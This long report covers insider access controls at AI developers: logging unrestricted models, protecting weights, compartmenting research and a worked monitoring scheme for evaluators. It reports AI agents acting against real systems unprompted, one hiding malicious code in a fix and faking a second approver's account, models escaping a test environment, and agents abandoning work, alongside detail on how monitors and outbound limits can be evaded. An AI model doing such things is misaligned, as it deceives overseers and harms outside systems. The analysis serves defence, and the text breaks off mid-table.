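Anthropic thinks the deletion was an accident and that the agent meant to remove no jobs except its own, but the company can't confirm this because it has no record of what the agent did. Nothing suggests that the employee wanted the jobs deleted, but an employee in that position also has no record to prove that they didn't. A log of the agent's instructions would protect an honest employee, as written reasons for searches protect FBI staff.

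The cluster had no rule preventing sessions from starting without logging. Logging could therefore miss some people or sessions. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks.

### What other developers have disclosed

Anthropic disclosed these failures voluntarily, partly, it said, so that other developers would look for the same gaps. In August The Next Web wrote that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic redacted one incident in full, and it asked a Claude model to review the draft. According to the review, that incident was among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models, and the company could have published an outline of it.

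OpenAI also gives testers access to models with safeguards off. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* says that in late August OpenAI reported on an incident of its own and set out plans to improve security around such models. OpenAI had also published an independent review of the incident. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models had used an unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment during an evaluation.

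Ranking developers by the failures they admit to would be a mistake, because organisations that look harder find more failures, as the Queensland hospital service did. A developer that searches 481 million transcripts and publishes the result will look worse than one that does neither.

### The changes announced in August 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models, running without cyber safeguards for testing, had got into real computer systems. The UK institute reported further incidents in early August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of 31 August, sets out the company's response. Several of the changes concern access:

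| Change | Whom it covers | State on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| A written scope for every test, and real-time checks against it | Anthropic and outside groups that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards | In force |
| Similar practices | Partners who use Mythos 5 | In preparation |
| Wider monitoring of agents after the event | Most other internal use of agents based on frontier models | In force |
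| Controls on running agents with weaker safeguards | Employees | Under construction |
| Fewer accounts with standing access to weights or customer data | Staff and automated accounts | Reduced in an effort that began in April |

The rule about scope comes closest to purpose-bound access. Every test prompt must state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. A monitor given the same scope watches the model's reasoning and actions, and if a run goes outside the scope, it alerts a person and ends the run. In effect, the stated scope serves as the purpose, and software can catch a violation in time to intervene, which an FBI reviewer who questions a search weeks later can't do.

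Anthropic also advises testers to word the scope as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a statement that may be false, such as "You do not have internet access". In the July incidents, the prompt included a statement of the second kind, although the internet was available. The company thinks this may have led the model to doubt that the systems it found were real.

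The controls for employees have the narrower aim of preventing staff from *accidentally* running agents with weaker safeguards. They would help with old instructions and forgotten settings, which caused two of the three failures described above. Stopping someone who deliberately seeks an unrestricted agent for a private purpose requires an approval rule as well as a safer default.

### A central record of AI development

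Anthropic's monitoring of internal use is partial and relies on samples. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic aims for "eyes on everything" by 1 January 2027. It wants complete, central records of all its critical AI development, and plans to have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems.

A central record would make each of the three failures easier to notice. An auditor could see that a group of contractors' traffic produced no classifier results, or that a labelling key had started reaching a new model. How much the record would help depends largely on what the company counts as "critical", since it did not consider the contractors' platforms risky until after the fault was discovered. Checking purpose also requires a record of what each person was supposed to be doing, to compare with their activity,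 and the published goal doesn't mention one.

The people who receive alerts about staff activity need to take them seriously. At Anthropic, software checks the tasks used to train models. Human reviewers dismissed some of its warnings as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now making warnings harder to dismiss. Reviewers of staff activity would also be tempted to dismiss alerts, perhaps more strongly, because following up an alert means questioning a colleague.

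Anthropic removed some details from the public roadmap to avoid revealing too much to attackers about its current protections, but it gives the full version to every full-time employee. Staff can therefore criticise the plan and notice when the company falls behind it. The audit also has to work against insiders who have read about it, as in the audit games of Blocki and colleagues.

By October 2026 Anthropic had also begun adding digital signatures to all text passing between its internal systems and its models. A signature shows whether anyone has altered the text, and the system had already caught one harmless fault. The signatures developed from a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. In principle, that check could show that a session labelled as normal had used a helpful-only variant. It couldn't distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, because they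 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. To tell those two apart, the log has to record which classifiers were running.

### How a prompt log differs from a search log

A session with a model reveals more about the user's purpose than a search term does, because it contains the user's questions in their own words, their follow-ups, and often an explanation of what they want. Suppose an evaluator has to compare two models on 40 virology questions. Her log should show the same 40 questions put to each model. If it also shows a dozen follow-ups to one of them about adapting a procedure to equipment she has at home, an auditor can tell, without asking her to state a purpose, that the comparison doesn't explain them.

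An insider can begin a session with an unrestricted model by giving a false account of a test, so the auditor needs something from outside the session, such as the test plan, to check that account against.

Open-ended research makes that comparison harder. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers told a group of Claude agents to find training data that looked harmless to a monitor but would make a model misaligned, meaning that it would behave in ways its developers did not intend. Someone trying to sabotage the company's models would look for the same data and might use similar prompts. The research is legitimate because it belongs to an approved project, and the prompts alone can't prove that the project exists.

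In the contractor review, about 95 per cent of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, which gives a rough idea of how often legitimate work looks dangerous. Hospital software can set aside most accesses to patient records because an appointment or a shared ward explains them. At an AI developer, the people with the best explanation for asking about dangerous biology also have access to the least restricted models, so setting their alerts aside would exclude the users an insider control is meant to check.

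In the experiment with the Claude agents, one agent wrote in a shared notebook that it would stop looking for new methods because the task amounted to getting around safety monitoring. Other agents read this and did the same. The researchers were following the automated scores, which looked normal, and did not open the notebook until three days had passed and somebody noticed that progress was slow.

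The log of an unrestricted model is also dangerous. A police log shows whom an officer looked up, but usually not everything the officer read. A full record of a biosecurity evaluation includes the model's answers, so anyone who can read the log can learn what the evaluator learned without using the model. The developer therefore has to control access to the log separately and limit it to a short list of auditors. Software can read the log first, as Sonnet 5 did, so that people open only the sessions that need human judgment.

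Agents act under a person's credentials but choose many of the steps themselves, which creates a problem few database auditors have faced. After a bad action, an auditor has to find out whether the person asked for it or the agent did it unprompted. Anthropic's monitors look for severe violations of what the user intended, among other things, which helps to identify actions the agent took unprompted. To identify bad actions the person asked for, the auditor must compare the user's instructions with their assigned work. A dishonest employee could otherwise blame the agent for an action they requested, or an honest employee might be blamed for one they didn't, so the log has to connect every action to the agent that took it, any agent that started that one, and the person at the beginning of the chain.

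Agents can also imitate the second person in two-party approval. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, according to ai.rud.is. The models had internet access, and in ten runs they acted against real targets without being told to. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add hidden malicious code to a public software project by attaching it to a genuine fix. It then used a second account it controlled to make it look as if someone else had approved the change. A developer that requires a second approver for an unrestricted model therefore has to confirm that the approval comes from a different human, not just a different account.

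## Model weights and dangerous research findings

A developer can close the account of someone who misuses a model, but it can't recall a copied file or a method an employee has memorised. Controls on weights and dangerous findings therefore have to prevent copying, because the thief may have passed on what they took before an auditor discovers the theft.

Two well-known models have already leaked permanently. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and somebody posted them on a public forum about a week later. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French developer, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of its models. That employee was an insider with legitimate access through the customer. RAND, a US research organisation, wrote in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that at least one of these leaks, and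 arguably both, irreversibly released one of the most capable models of its time.

Stealing a model is also far cheaper than training one. RAND put the reported cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). To run a stolen model, a thief needs only computers and the model's architecture, the design that the weights fit into, and might be able to work out the architecture from the we ​ights file.

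### Who can read the weights

Most people who use a model never need to open the weights file. RAND recommended that even authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy. For example, a researcher can fine-tune a model by sending in training signals and getting results back. The security team has to check such tools carefully, because if a tool can return any single number from the file, someone could run it repeatedly until they had every number.

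Some research doesn't fit this arrangement, because popular software for debugging models or studying their internals needs to read the whole weight file. RAND suggested doing this work in a room whose computers have no outside connection, with checks to stop people carrying storage devices in or out.

It also suggested limiting how many people have each kind of access: 100 who can run their own code on the weights with restricted output, 50 who can use the isolated room, and 20 who can make copies. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

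Suppose one employee in 1,000 would steal the weights given the chance. If 1,000 people can copy them, the chance that at least one would steal them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 20 people it is about 2 per cent. But a foreign intelligence service would try to recruit or threaten those 20 in particular, so the real risk doesn't fall that far.

Anthropic listed ten controls on its weights in February 2026. Most of them do more to stop an outsider with stolen credentials than an approved insider:

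| Control | How it works | What an approved insider could still try |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party approval | A second employee must agree to each request for access | Give a false reason |
| Outbound limits | The network caps how fast data can leave | Copy slowly |
| Approved software only | Staff devices run only programs the company has checked | Misuse an approved program |
| Hardware keys | Signing in requires a physical token, which won't work on a fake login page | Use their own token |
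| Short sessions | Privileged cloud accounts must sign in again every hour | Sign in again |
| Network restrictions | The system rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations | Work from an approved location |

Hardware keys do have one benefit against insiders, because an employee who lends one out has to go without it. Snowden's colleagues could give him their credentials and still use them.

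Two-party approval comes closest to purpose-bound access. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a version in which the employee must also give a justification and the access expires automatically. Anthropic planned to reduce the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so there were evidently some ways around them in 2025.

### How long a theft would take

Outbound limits use the size of the weights against the thief. The time needed to copy a file is

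time = size of file ÷ rate of transfer.

RAND wrote in 2024 that some frontier models were already 1 terabyte or larger. A thief could copy 1 terabyte in a little over two hours over an ordinary fast connection of 1 gigabit per second. RAND gives the example of a server that releases only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying the same file would take about 285 years.

A thief may not need the whole file, however. Models still work fairly well when each number is rounded to 4 bits, which would shrink a file of 16-bit numbers to a quarter of its size. RAND warned that even a quarter of the weights might be enough to give someone dangerous capabilities. It also suggested a looser limit for researchers, with up to 50 accounts that could each take out 1 GB a month. For a 1-terabyte model, the times would be:

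| What the thief needs | One server at 400 kilobytes an hour | One account at 1 GB a month | All 50 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file (1,000 GB) | 285 years | 83 years | 20 months |
| A 4-bit copy (250 GB) | 71 years | 21 years | 5 months |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy (62.5 GB) | 18 years | 5 years | About 5 weeks |

Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but one administrator might be able to use all 50 accounts. Together they could release 600 GB a year, or 60 per cent of the file. RAND suggested in the same passage that the total should stay below 1 per cent, so a developer with a model of this size would need much smaller quotas. RAND advised developers setting a limit to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the file.

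The limit only has to hold for longer than the developer takes to notice the copying. Noticing can take a long time. John Hunt, for example, improperly searched Minnesota's driver records for nearly five years. An alarm triggered only by bursts of traffic would miss someone who copies a little every day, so the system must also track the total each account has taken out since it was opened.

Strict limits on output can interfere with ordinary service. For its second-highest security level, RAND suggested that the data a protected site sends out each year should total no more than 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a 1-terabyte model, that is about 1,600 bytes, or roughly 260 English words, a second. Answering ten customers at once could use up the whole allowance. Some of RAND's experts thought output limits were extremely useful and cost little, while others called them ineffective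 and very disruptive. The limits are probably much easier to apply to research computers than to a popular public service.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and described five levels of protection, each meant to stop a more capable attacker:

| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
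| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million, or an insider with fewer resources |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks to a developer at SL2, but protection against them begins only at SL3. At that level, the developer investigates people with access to the weights every six months and trains all staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cited a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking information, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Jack Teixeira's colleagues had also noticed worrying behaviour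 before he was arrested.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5, the top security level, out of reach. It thought some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force has since been working to turn SL5 into a standard that companies can adopt.

### Where developers stood in 2026

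Anthropic calls its standard for weights ASL-3, which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. RAND's level is meant to stop insiders, but Anthropic's excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it covers. The company defines them by access instead of skill, as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

The standard therefore covers a salesperson who tries to break into those systems, but not an engineer who could ask a colleague to approve a request. Two-party approval would still make theft harder for the engineer, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it would be enough. Read literally, the definition could also include people who maintain the machines at cloud companies.

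In Anthropic's August 2026 report, the standard still did not cover sophisticated insiders. According to ai.rud.is, the company said that no frontier developer could yet protect its weights against them and the most capable states. The report again listed ten controls but redacted caveats on six without identifying which, so an outsider can't tell which are weaker than they sound. Anthropic also expected weights to become more tempting to steal as it closes other ways of copying a model's abilities.

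Security improved during the year. In April Anthropic began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. By the end of August, its computing clusters blocked all outbound traffic by default. This is a stronger starting point than limiting the speed of outbound transfers, because someone has to open a route before any data can leave.

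Other developers have said less. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. The speaker acknowledged that companies don't publish this. If the guess is right, many developers have only begun to build protection against insiders.

### Engineers who took trade secrets

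The best-documented thefts by insiders at technology companies involve trade secrets other than model weights. Weights probably count as trade secrets, but the term also covers chip designs, customer lists and source code, most of which are far easier to carry away.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. According to the US indictment, he copied text from the files into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He began in May 2022. In December 2023 Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company, and only then did it discover most of the uploads. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

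Several of the controls on weights would have done little to stop him. A notes app is likely to be on any list of approved software. Prosecutors said he took more than two thousand pages, which is about 6 megabytes as plain text. Even at 400 kilobytes an hour, he could have sent that out in 15 hours.

In 2007, border officers at a Chicago airport stopped Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola engineer whose case RAND cites, with more than 1,000 paper and electronic documents and a one-way ticket to China. In 2012, a judge convicted her of stealing trade secrets but acquitted her of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would. The espionage law takes purpose into account, unlike the hacking law in Nathan Van Buren's case, but prosecutors failed to prove Jin's purpose.

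In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok model before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The next month, a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. The order doesn't establish that the allegations are true. Such an order can keep someone away from a competitor while the parties look for the files, but it protects the files only if the person obeys it and hasn't already shared them.

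### Methods that fit in a conversation

A method for building better models can be harder to protect than the models themselves. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to such methods, drawing on 20 experts. An important idea may exist in code, documents, chat messages and the memory of everyone who worked on it. The experts thought that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

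Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately. Using a stolen method takes data, computers and skilled engineers, but the thief can use it to improve every later model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a stolen method can save a competitor a lot of money.

Limits on outbound data barely affect something this small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead rely mainly on compartments, which become stricter at each of their five levels:

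| Level | How the developer divides information | Effect on staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary access controls | Very little |
| 2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Little |
| 3 | Formal compartments, with lists of members and monitoring of what passes between them | No personal devices or removable drives for AI research |
| 4 | Encryption separates compartments, even from administrators | Travel rules, searches on leaving and compulsory holidays |
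| 5 | Nobody belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments | No remote work on the methods, and possibly living on site |

Banks have long used compulsory holidays as a precaution, because a colleague who takes over someone's work may notice what that person was hiding. At the fourth level, a spy employed by the company should be able to reach only one area of its research.

Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas, so the strictest compartments could slow the work they protect. The experts largely agreed that strong protection is burdensome, but they disagreed about whether it is worthwhile, which depends on the method being protected and on who wants to steal it.

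AI assistants can also leak information between compartments. If a coding assistant can read all of the company's code, an employee outside a project could ask it how the project works and get an answer. To prevent this, the developer has to limit the assistant's access to what the person asking is allowed to see.

OpenAI adopted compartments that it called "tents". The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that staff working on its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, had to check that colleagues were in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in shared office spaces. The company also kept some of its technology on computers without a network connection. It had tightened security after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a competing model, which OpenAI suspected was trained on answers from OpenAI's models. Tents wouldn't prevent that kind of copying, because a competitor can collect a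 model's answers as a customer.

A tent controls who is told about a project, but it doesn't record what members say in conversation. If a member describes the method to a friend at another company over dinner, the developer can't easily distinguish that from an ordinary social meeting. To prevent or detect this kind of leak, a developer has to depend on the loyalty of a small group and on colleagues who report what they notice.

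### Weaknesses in encryption

Some findings are dangerous because anyone could use them to cause harm, whether or not they would help a competitor. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, separate from research Anthropic had published on 30 November. US officials urged a faster move to newer methods, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

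In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, says the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but it does not announce a pause.

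The developer has to control both who may open the documents describing a cryptographic weakness and who may use its strongest models for cryptography, because a model that found a weakness once may be able to find it again. An employee who isn't allowed to read the finding but knows from the news that a weakness exists could ask an unrestricted model to look for it.

The finding can't stay within a small group for long, because the engineers who maintain the affected systems have to learn enough to replace the weak parts, and most of them work for other organisations. It also doesn't need to stay secret for as long as model weights do, because it is much less dangerous once those systems have changed. But someone who recorded encrypted messages before the change might still be able to read them.

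*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. This is a strong objection to a long pause, which would delay the people trying to fix the weaknesses without stopping anyone elsewhere from finding them. It applies much less to keeping the details within a small group for a limited time, if the group has a deadline for telling the people who can make the repairs.

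## A worked access scheme for an unrestricted model

In this hypothetical example, twelve evaluators at an AI developer need an unrestricted model for two weeks to measure how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. They only need to send it prompts, so they get no access to its weights. The scheme below does not describe any company's practice, and its figures are invented unless attributed to a named source.

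### Registering the study

Before anyone gets access, the team leader registers the project:

| Entry | What the team leader writes |
|---|---|
| Aim | Find out whether the new model helps biologists more than the previous one |
| Permitted topics | The questions in the test plan, and follow-ups needed to grade the answers |
| Outside the study | Other weapons, computer security, everyday coding, anything about an evaluator's own equipment |
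| Model | One named version, prompts only |
| People | Twelve names, each with a task in the test plan |
| Dates | Day 1 to day 14 |
| Limit | 50 sessions per person per day |

The team expects to run 2,400 sessions a week, or 40 per evaluator per working day. That is too many to type by hand, but evaluators can run most of the test questions from a script. The daily limit is a form of rate limiting, one of the safeguards that Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report on.

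One person outside the team then approves or refuses the request. Stix and colleagues recommend that developers set up a permanent team to oversee internal use of their most advanced models, and the approver could come from such a team. The approver needs to know enough biology to understand the test plan, and should ask why each of the twelve people on the list needs the unrestricted model. If four of them only grade answers, they can work from transcripts, and the list shrinks to eight.

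The approver should also ask why the study needs 14 days. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte tested helpful-only and standard versions of Claude Opus 4 over three days, according to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Twelve people with access for 14 days have 168 person-days of access. If each person needs only three days, opening each account only for its user's three days reduces the total to 36.

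Access closes automatically at the end of day 14. An extension needs a new request, which goes to the same approver so that the team can't look for a more lenient one.

### Checking that logging is still on

The exemption should switch off blocking and nothing else. The system sends a copy of every session to a server run by the security team, where the evaluators and their managers can't change it. The copy records the person's name, the questions, the answers and which classifiers were running.

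Someone has to test this, because the setting that exempted Anthropic's contractors from blocking also turned off the record. Before the study starts, and every morning while it lasts, a security engineer sends three harmful-looking prompts through the same exemption that the evaluators use. The prompts could ask about an invented pathogen, so that the answers are no use to anyone. They should also fall clearly outside the registered topics, since the automated screen looks for departures from the study. The engineer then confirms that

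- the model answered, which shows that blocking is off as intended
- the log contains each prompt and answer in full
- the screen raised an alert
- a reviewer opened the alert and responded to it.

If even one prompt is missing from the log, the system should close all twelve accounts until someone finds the fault. A missing alert is harder to interpret because a working screen sometimes misses bad sessions. If it misses one in ten, and its misses are independent, it will miss all three prompts only once in 1,000 mornings. With a daily test, a logging fault would affect at most about 480 sessions instead of going unnoticed for months.

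The reviewers shouldn't know which alerts are tests, so that the engineer can also learn how often the reviewers recognise misuse. The results apply only to misuse as blatant as the test prompts.

The engineer should also try to turn the logging off. Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 report that there were some simple ways to disable its monitoring of internal use, according to thezvi. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested that monitoring and found several more weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

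### What the reviewers would catch

Reviewers who don't work with the evaluators read a random 5 per cent of sessions. They recognise misuse 80 per cent of the time when they see it, so the chance that they catch a given bad session is

0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04,

or 4 per cent.

The developer therefore adds an automated screen. A second model receives the project's registration along with each session and judges whether the two match. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of bad sessions and 1 per cent of proper ones, and reviewers read everything it flags. They now read a bad session if the screen flags it or if it falls in the random 5 per cent. The chance of catching it becomes

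(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) × 0.8 = 0.724,

or about 72 per cent. Nearly all the sessions are proper, so the screen raises roughly 24 false alerts a week. At ten minutes a session, the workload is:

| What reviewers read | Sessions a week | Hours a week | Chance of catching one bad session |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 5% | 120 | 20 | 4% |
| Alerts only | 24 | 4 | 72% |
| Alerts and a random 5% | About 143 | About 24 | 72% |
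| Everything | 2,400 | 400 | 80% |

Reading everything would take ten full-time reviewers for twelve evaluators. Adding a second reader for each alert is a much better use of reviewers' time. If the two readers make mistakes independently, at least one of them will recognise a bad session 96 per cent of the time when they read it. This would raise the chance of catching a given bad session to about 87 per cent and take four more hours a week.

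The random sample is there to find kinds of misuse that the screen doesn't recognise at all, although it takes twenty hours and adds less than half a percentage point. thezvi criticises Anthropic's monitoring on similar grounds, because it leaves out any step in which the model doesn't use a tool. He argues that a developer should never create a zone that is completely safe from monitoring, even if it can't think of anything that could go wrong there. In a biology study, most of the danger is in ordinary questions and answers, which use no tools.

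Scripts could make a fuller review practical. If 2,000 of the weekly sessions contain only prompts copied exactly from the test plan, a simple program can confirm the match. Reviewers could read the other 400 in about 67 hours a week, less than two people's work.

### Keeping false alarms low

The reviewers' workload depends heavily on the 1 per cent false alarm rate. A screen that looked for dangerous biology would flag most of this study, because the evaluators' job is to ask about it. If it flagged half of all sessions, reviewers would need 200 hours a week to read the alerts. The screen therefore has to look for departures from the test plan, which it can do well only if the plan is specific.

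A developer could add a second filter to remove false alarms. Anthropic did this in its monitoring, and researchers then read about 50 records of agents' work a week. According to thezvi, the filter cut false alarms by a factor of around 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Such losses may be unavoidable when monitoring a whole company's traffic. In this study, a filter that discarded half of the true alerts would lower the chance of catching a bad session to about 36 per cent while saving less than four hours a week.

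The screen can also hold back the model's answer until a reviewer has looked at the alert. If each false alert takes an hour to clear, the evaluators lose a total of 24 hours a week, or two hours each. That delay seems acceptable, because if a reviewer only reads the session the next day, the person has already seen the answer.

### Which assumptions matter

The 72 per cent figure assumes that reviewers are as good at recognising the bad sessions the screen misses as the ones it flags. The assumption makes little difference. The figure rises to 80 per cent if the sessions the screen misses are also the ones that would fool a reviewer, and falls to about 70 if a reviewer would always recognise them.

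It matters much more whether the chance of catching one session is independent of the chance of catching the next. Suppose that one insider in ten has learned to word questions so that the screen never flags them, and that one in five has a cover story that every reviewer believes. A single bad session still has a 72 per cent chance of discovery, but further sessions hardly raise it:

| Bad sessions | Caught, if each session is independent | Caught, if the same insiders always get through |
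|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% |
| 3 | 98% | 73% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 75% |

The truth is probably between the two columns, because a careless insider will make different mistakes on different days, but a careful one will find wording that works and keep using it.

The second reader is also much less useful if both readers believe the same cover story. The reviewer could test the story by asking the team leader whether the evaluator's task called for those questions, without naming the evaluator.

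None of these figures covers an evaluator who memorises the answers to the assigned questions. The developer can only limit how many people could do this and choose them carefully.

### Closing the accounts

On day 14 the system cancels the twelve accounts and any keys that let software use the model. The security engineer then tries each of them to confirm that it no longer works. Cancelling the keys also protects against theft, because an expired key is useless to anyone who buys it. Anthropic also pays outside firms to search the dark web for leaked keys, particularly from organisations with exemptions.

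Someone who leaves the team on day 5 should lose access that day. The security team also deletes answers saved on the evaluators' computers, keeping only what the final report needs. Otherwise the most dangerous material from the study would stay on twelve laptops after the accounts close.

### Delay to safety research

If approval takes two working days and the evaluators have nothing else to do, the developer loses 24 person-days. The team can avoid most of this by registering the study while it is still writing the test questions. A release deadline is a more serious problem, because managers may press the approver to hurry or cut the study short. The developer can reduce that pressure by delaying the release whenever approval is late.

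Adding controls in a hurry can be more disruptive. After its models got into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic paused cyber evaluations of its unreleased models by outside groups and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still closed at the end of August 2026. The comparison is loose because those controls were meant to contain models, not staff.

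The scheme suits a study with a fixed list of questions. It works less well for an evaluator who notices something strange on day 5 and wants to follow it up, which is often how researchers find unexpected dangers. The registration could allow each evaluator ten exploratory sessions a week on any biological topic, provided a reviewer reads all of them. That would be 120 sessions and 20 more hours of reading. A dishonest evaluator could use these sessions as an excuse to ask unusual questions, but the reviewer would see every question.

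### Reading colleagues' sessions

Some evaluators will dislike having colleagues read their work. People also tell chatbots private things, and a manager could search the logs for signs that someone is unhappy, slow or talking to journalists. Safety researchers may have more reason to worry than most, because their job can include criticising their employer.

The developer can limit the intrusion by monitoring only the accounts used for the study. The evaluators keep their normal accounts for everything else, so they don't need to mention private matters to the unrestricted model. The developer should tell them before they join that reviewers will read some of their sessions. Reviewers should be allowed to open the log only to check use against the registration, and the system should record each time they do. Otherwise the reviewers would have the kind of unchecked access that the scheme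 takes away from the evaluators.

Monitoring can't reveal that someone is threatening an evaluator's family. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report whether employees who think they are being targeted have a confidential way to say so. The twelve evaluators especially need one, because a foreign intelligence service that obtained the list of their names would know whom to approach. The list should therefore be confidential.

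### A log worth stealing

By the end of the study, the log contains 4,800 sessions. An evaluator sees only some of the answers, but anyone who copied the log would have all of them, sorted by question.

One response is to keep less data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic introduced a system for business customers that combines automated monitoring for misuse with "zero data retention", meaning the company doesn't keep their conversations. The evaluators' developer can't go that far, because reviewers need to read sessions. It may also discover months later that the screen was faulty and have to search everything again, as Anthropic did after the contractor failure.

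A compromise is to keep the questions for several years and delete the answers after 90 days, except in sessions that are still under investigation. The questions usually reveal more about what someone wanted, and the answers contain most of the dangerous information. While the answers exist, the developer can encrypt them so that two reviewers have to agree to open a session.

### Pressure to widen the exemption

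On day 3, a thirteenth person asks to join because a colleague is ill. Because the model is already running, another team asks to use it for a chemistry test. Requests like these may each be reasonable, but together they can turn a two-week exemption for twelve people into standing access for sixty. At the same rate of use, sixty people would run 12,000 sessions a week, and reviewers would need about 119 hours to read the alerts and the random sample.

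The developer can limit access to what its reviewers have time to check. If it has 24 hours of review a week, it can run this study, and the chemistry team has to wait or bring in its own reviewers. Managers then see how much review time a wider exemption would take before they agree to it, rather than after a backlog of alerts has formed.

Managers may also want to cut the review because it never seems to find anything. If one employee in 1,000 would misuse the model, a team of twelve has about a 1.2 per cent chance of including such a person. The developer could expect to run more than 80 studies before one included such a person, and every alert until then would be false. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had given less priority to checking customers' conversations after the event because it had not found the results "actionable enough to prioritize". That may have been a sensible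 use of staff time, since its classifiers were blocking most dangerous exchanges as they happened, but evaluators with an exemption are not blocked.

### Narrow models that the developer deletes

The developer could also give the evaluators a fine-tuned version of its normal model instead of a general unrestricted one. This version would answer the kinds of biology question in the test plan but still refuse to help with other weapons or computer attacks, and the developer would delete it after day 14. Because a model's refusals are a weak safeguard on their own, the developer would leave the blocking classifiers on for every subject except the one under study.

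An evaluator who asked about another subject would then get a refusal as well as an alert. After the deletion, there would be no unrestricted model for an insider to misuse or steal. The developer would still need to log and review sessions, since the narrow version gives dangerous answers on the subject it was made for.

Deletion only works if the developer finds every copy, including backups and versions saved partway through training. Even then, an employee who has the training examples and permission to fine-tune the normal model could recreate the narrow version. The developer would have to guard both the examples and fine-tuning access, and the examples are easier to copy than the weights because they are much smaller.

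If a narrow model still refuses some questions close to the study's subject, evaluators may mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge and conclude that the model is safer than it is. Fine-tuning may also weaken refusals on subjects the developer meant to keep restricted, so the developer has to test each narrow version before anyone uses it. A company that assesses four models a year in five subjects would have to make and test twenty narrow versions instead of four general ones.

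Narrow versions therefore make most sense for studies like this one, which have a written list of questions and a fixed end. They work poorly for open-ended red-teaming, because the experts are looking for dangers nobody has listed, and a narrow model might refuse the questions that would reveal them. The developer would still need a general unrestricted model for that work, but could limit access to a few named people for a few days and have a reviewer read every session.

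## Misuse by leaders and administrators, and outside checks

The approver, the security engineer and the reviewers who check on the twelve evaluators all work for the same company. If its chief executive asked for the unrestricted model with logging turned off, they could block the request only by refusing the person who decides whether they keep their jobs. An administrator who maintains the system might be able to get that access and turn off the logging without asking anyone.

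| Control | What an executive could do | What an administrator could do |
|---|---|---|
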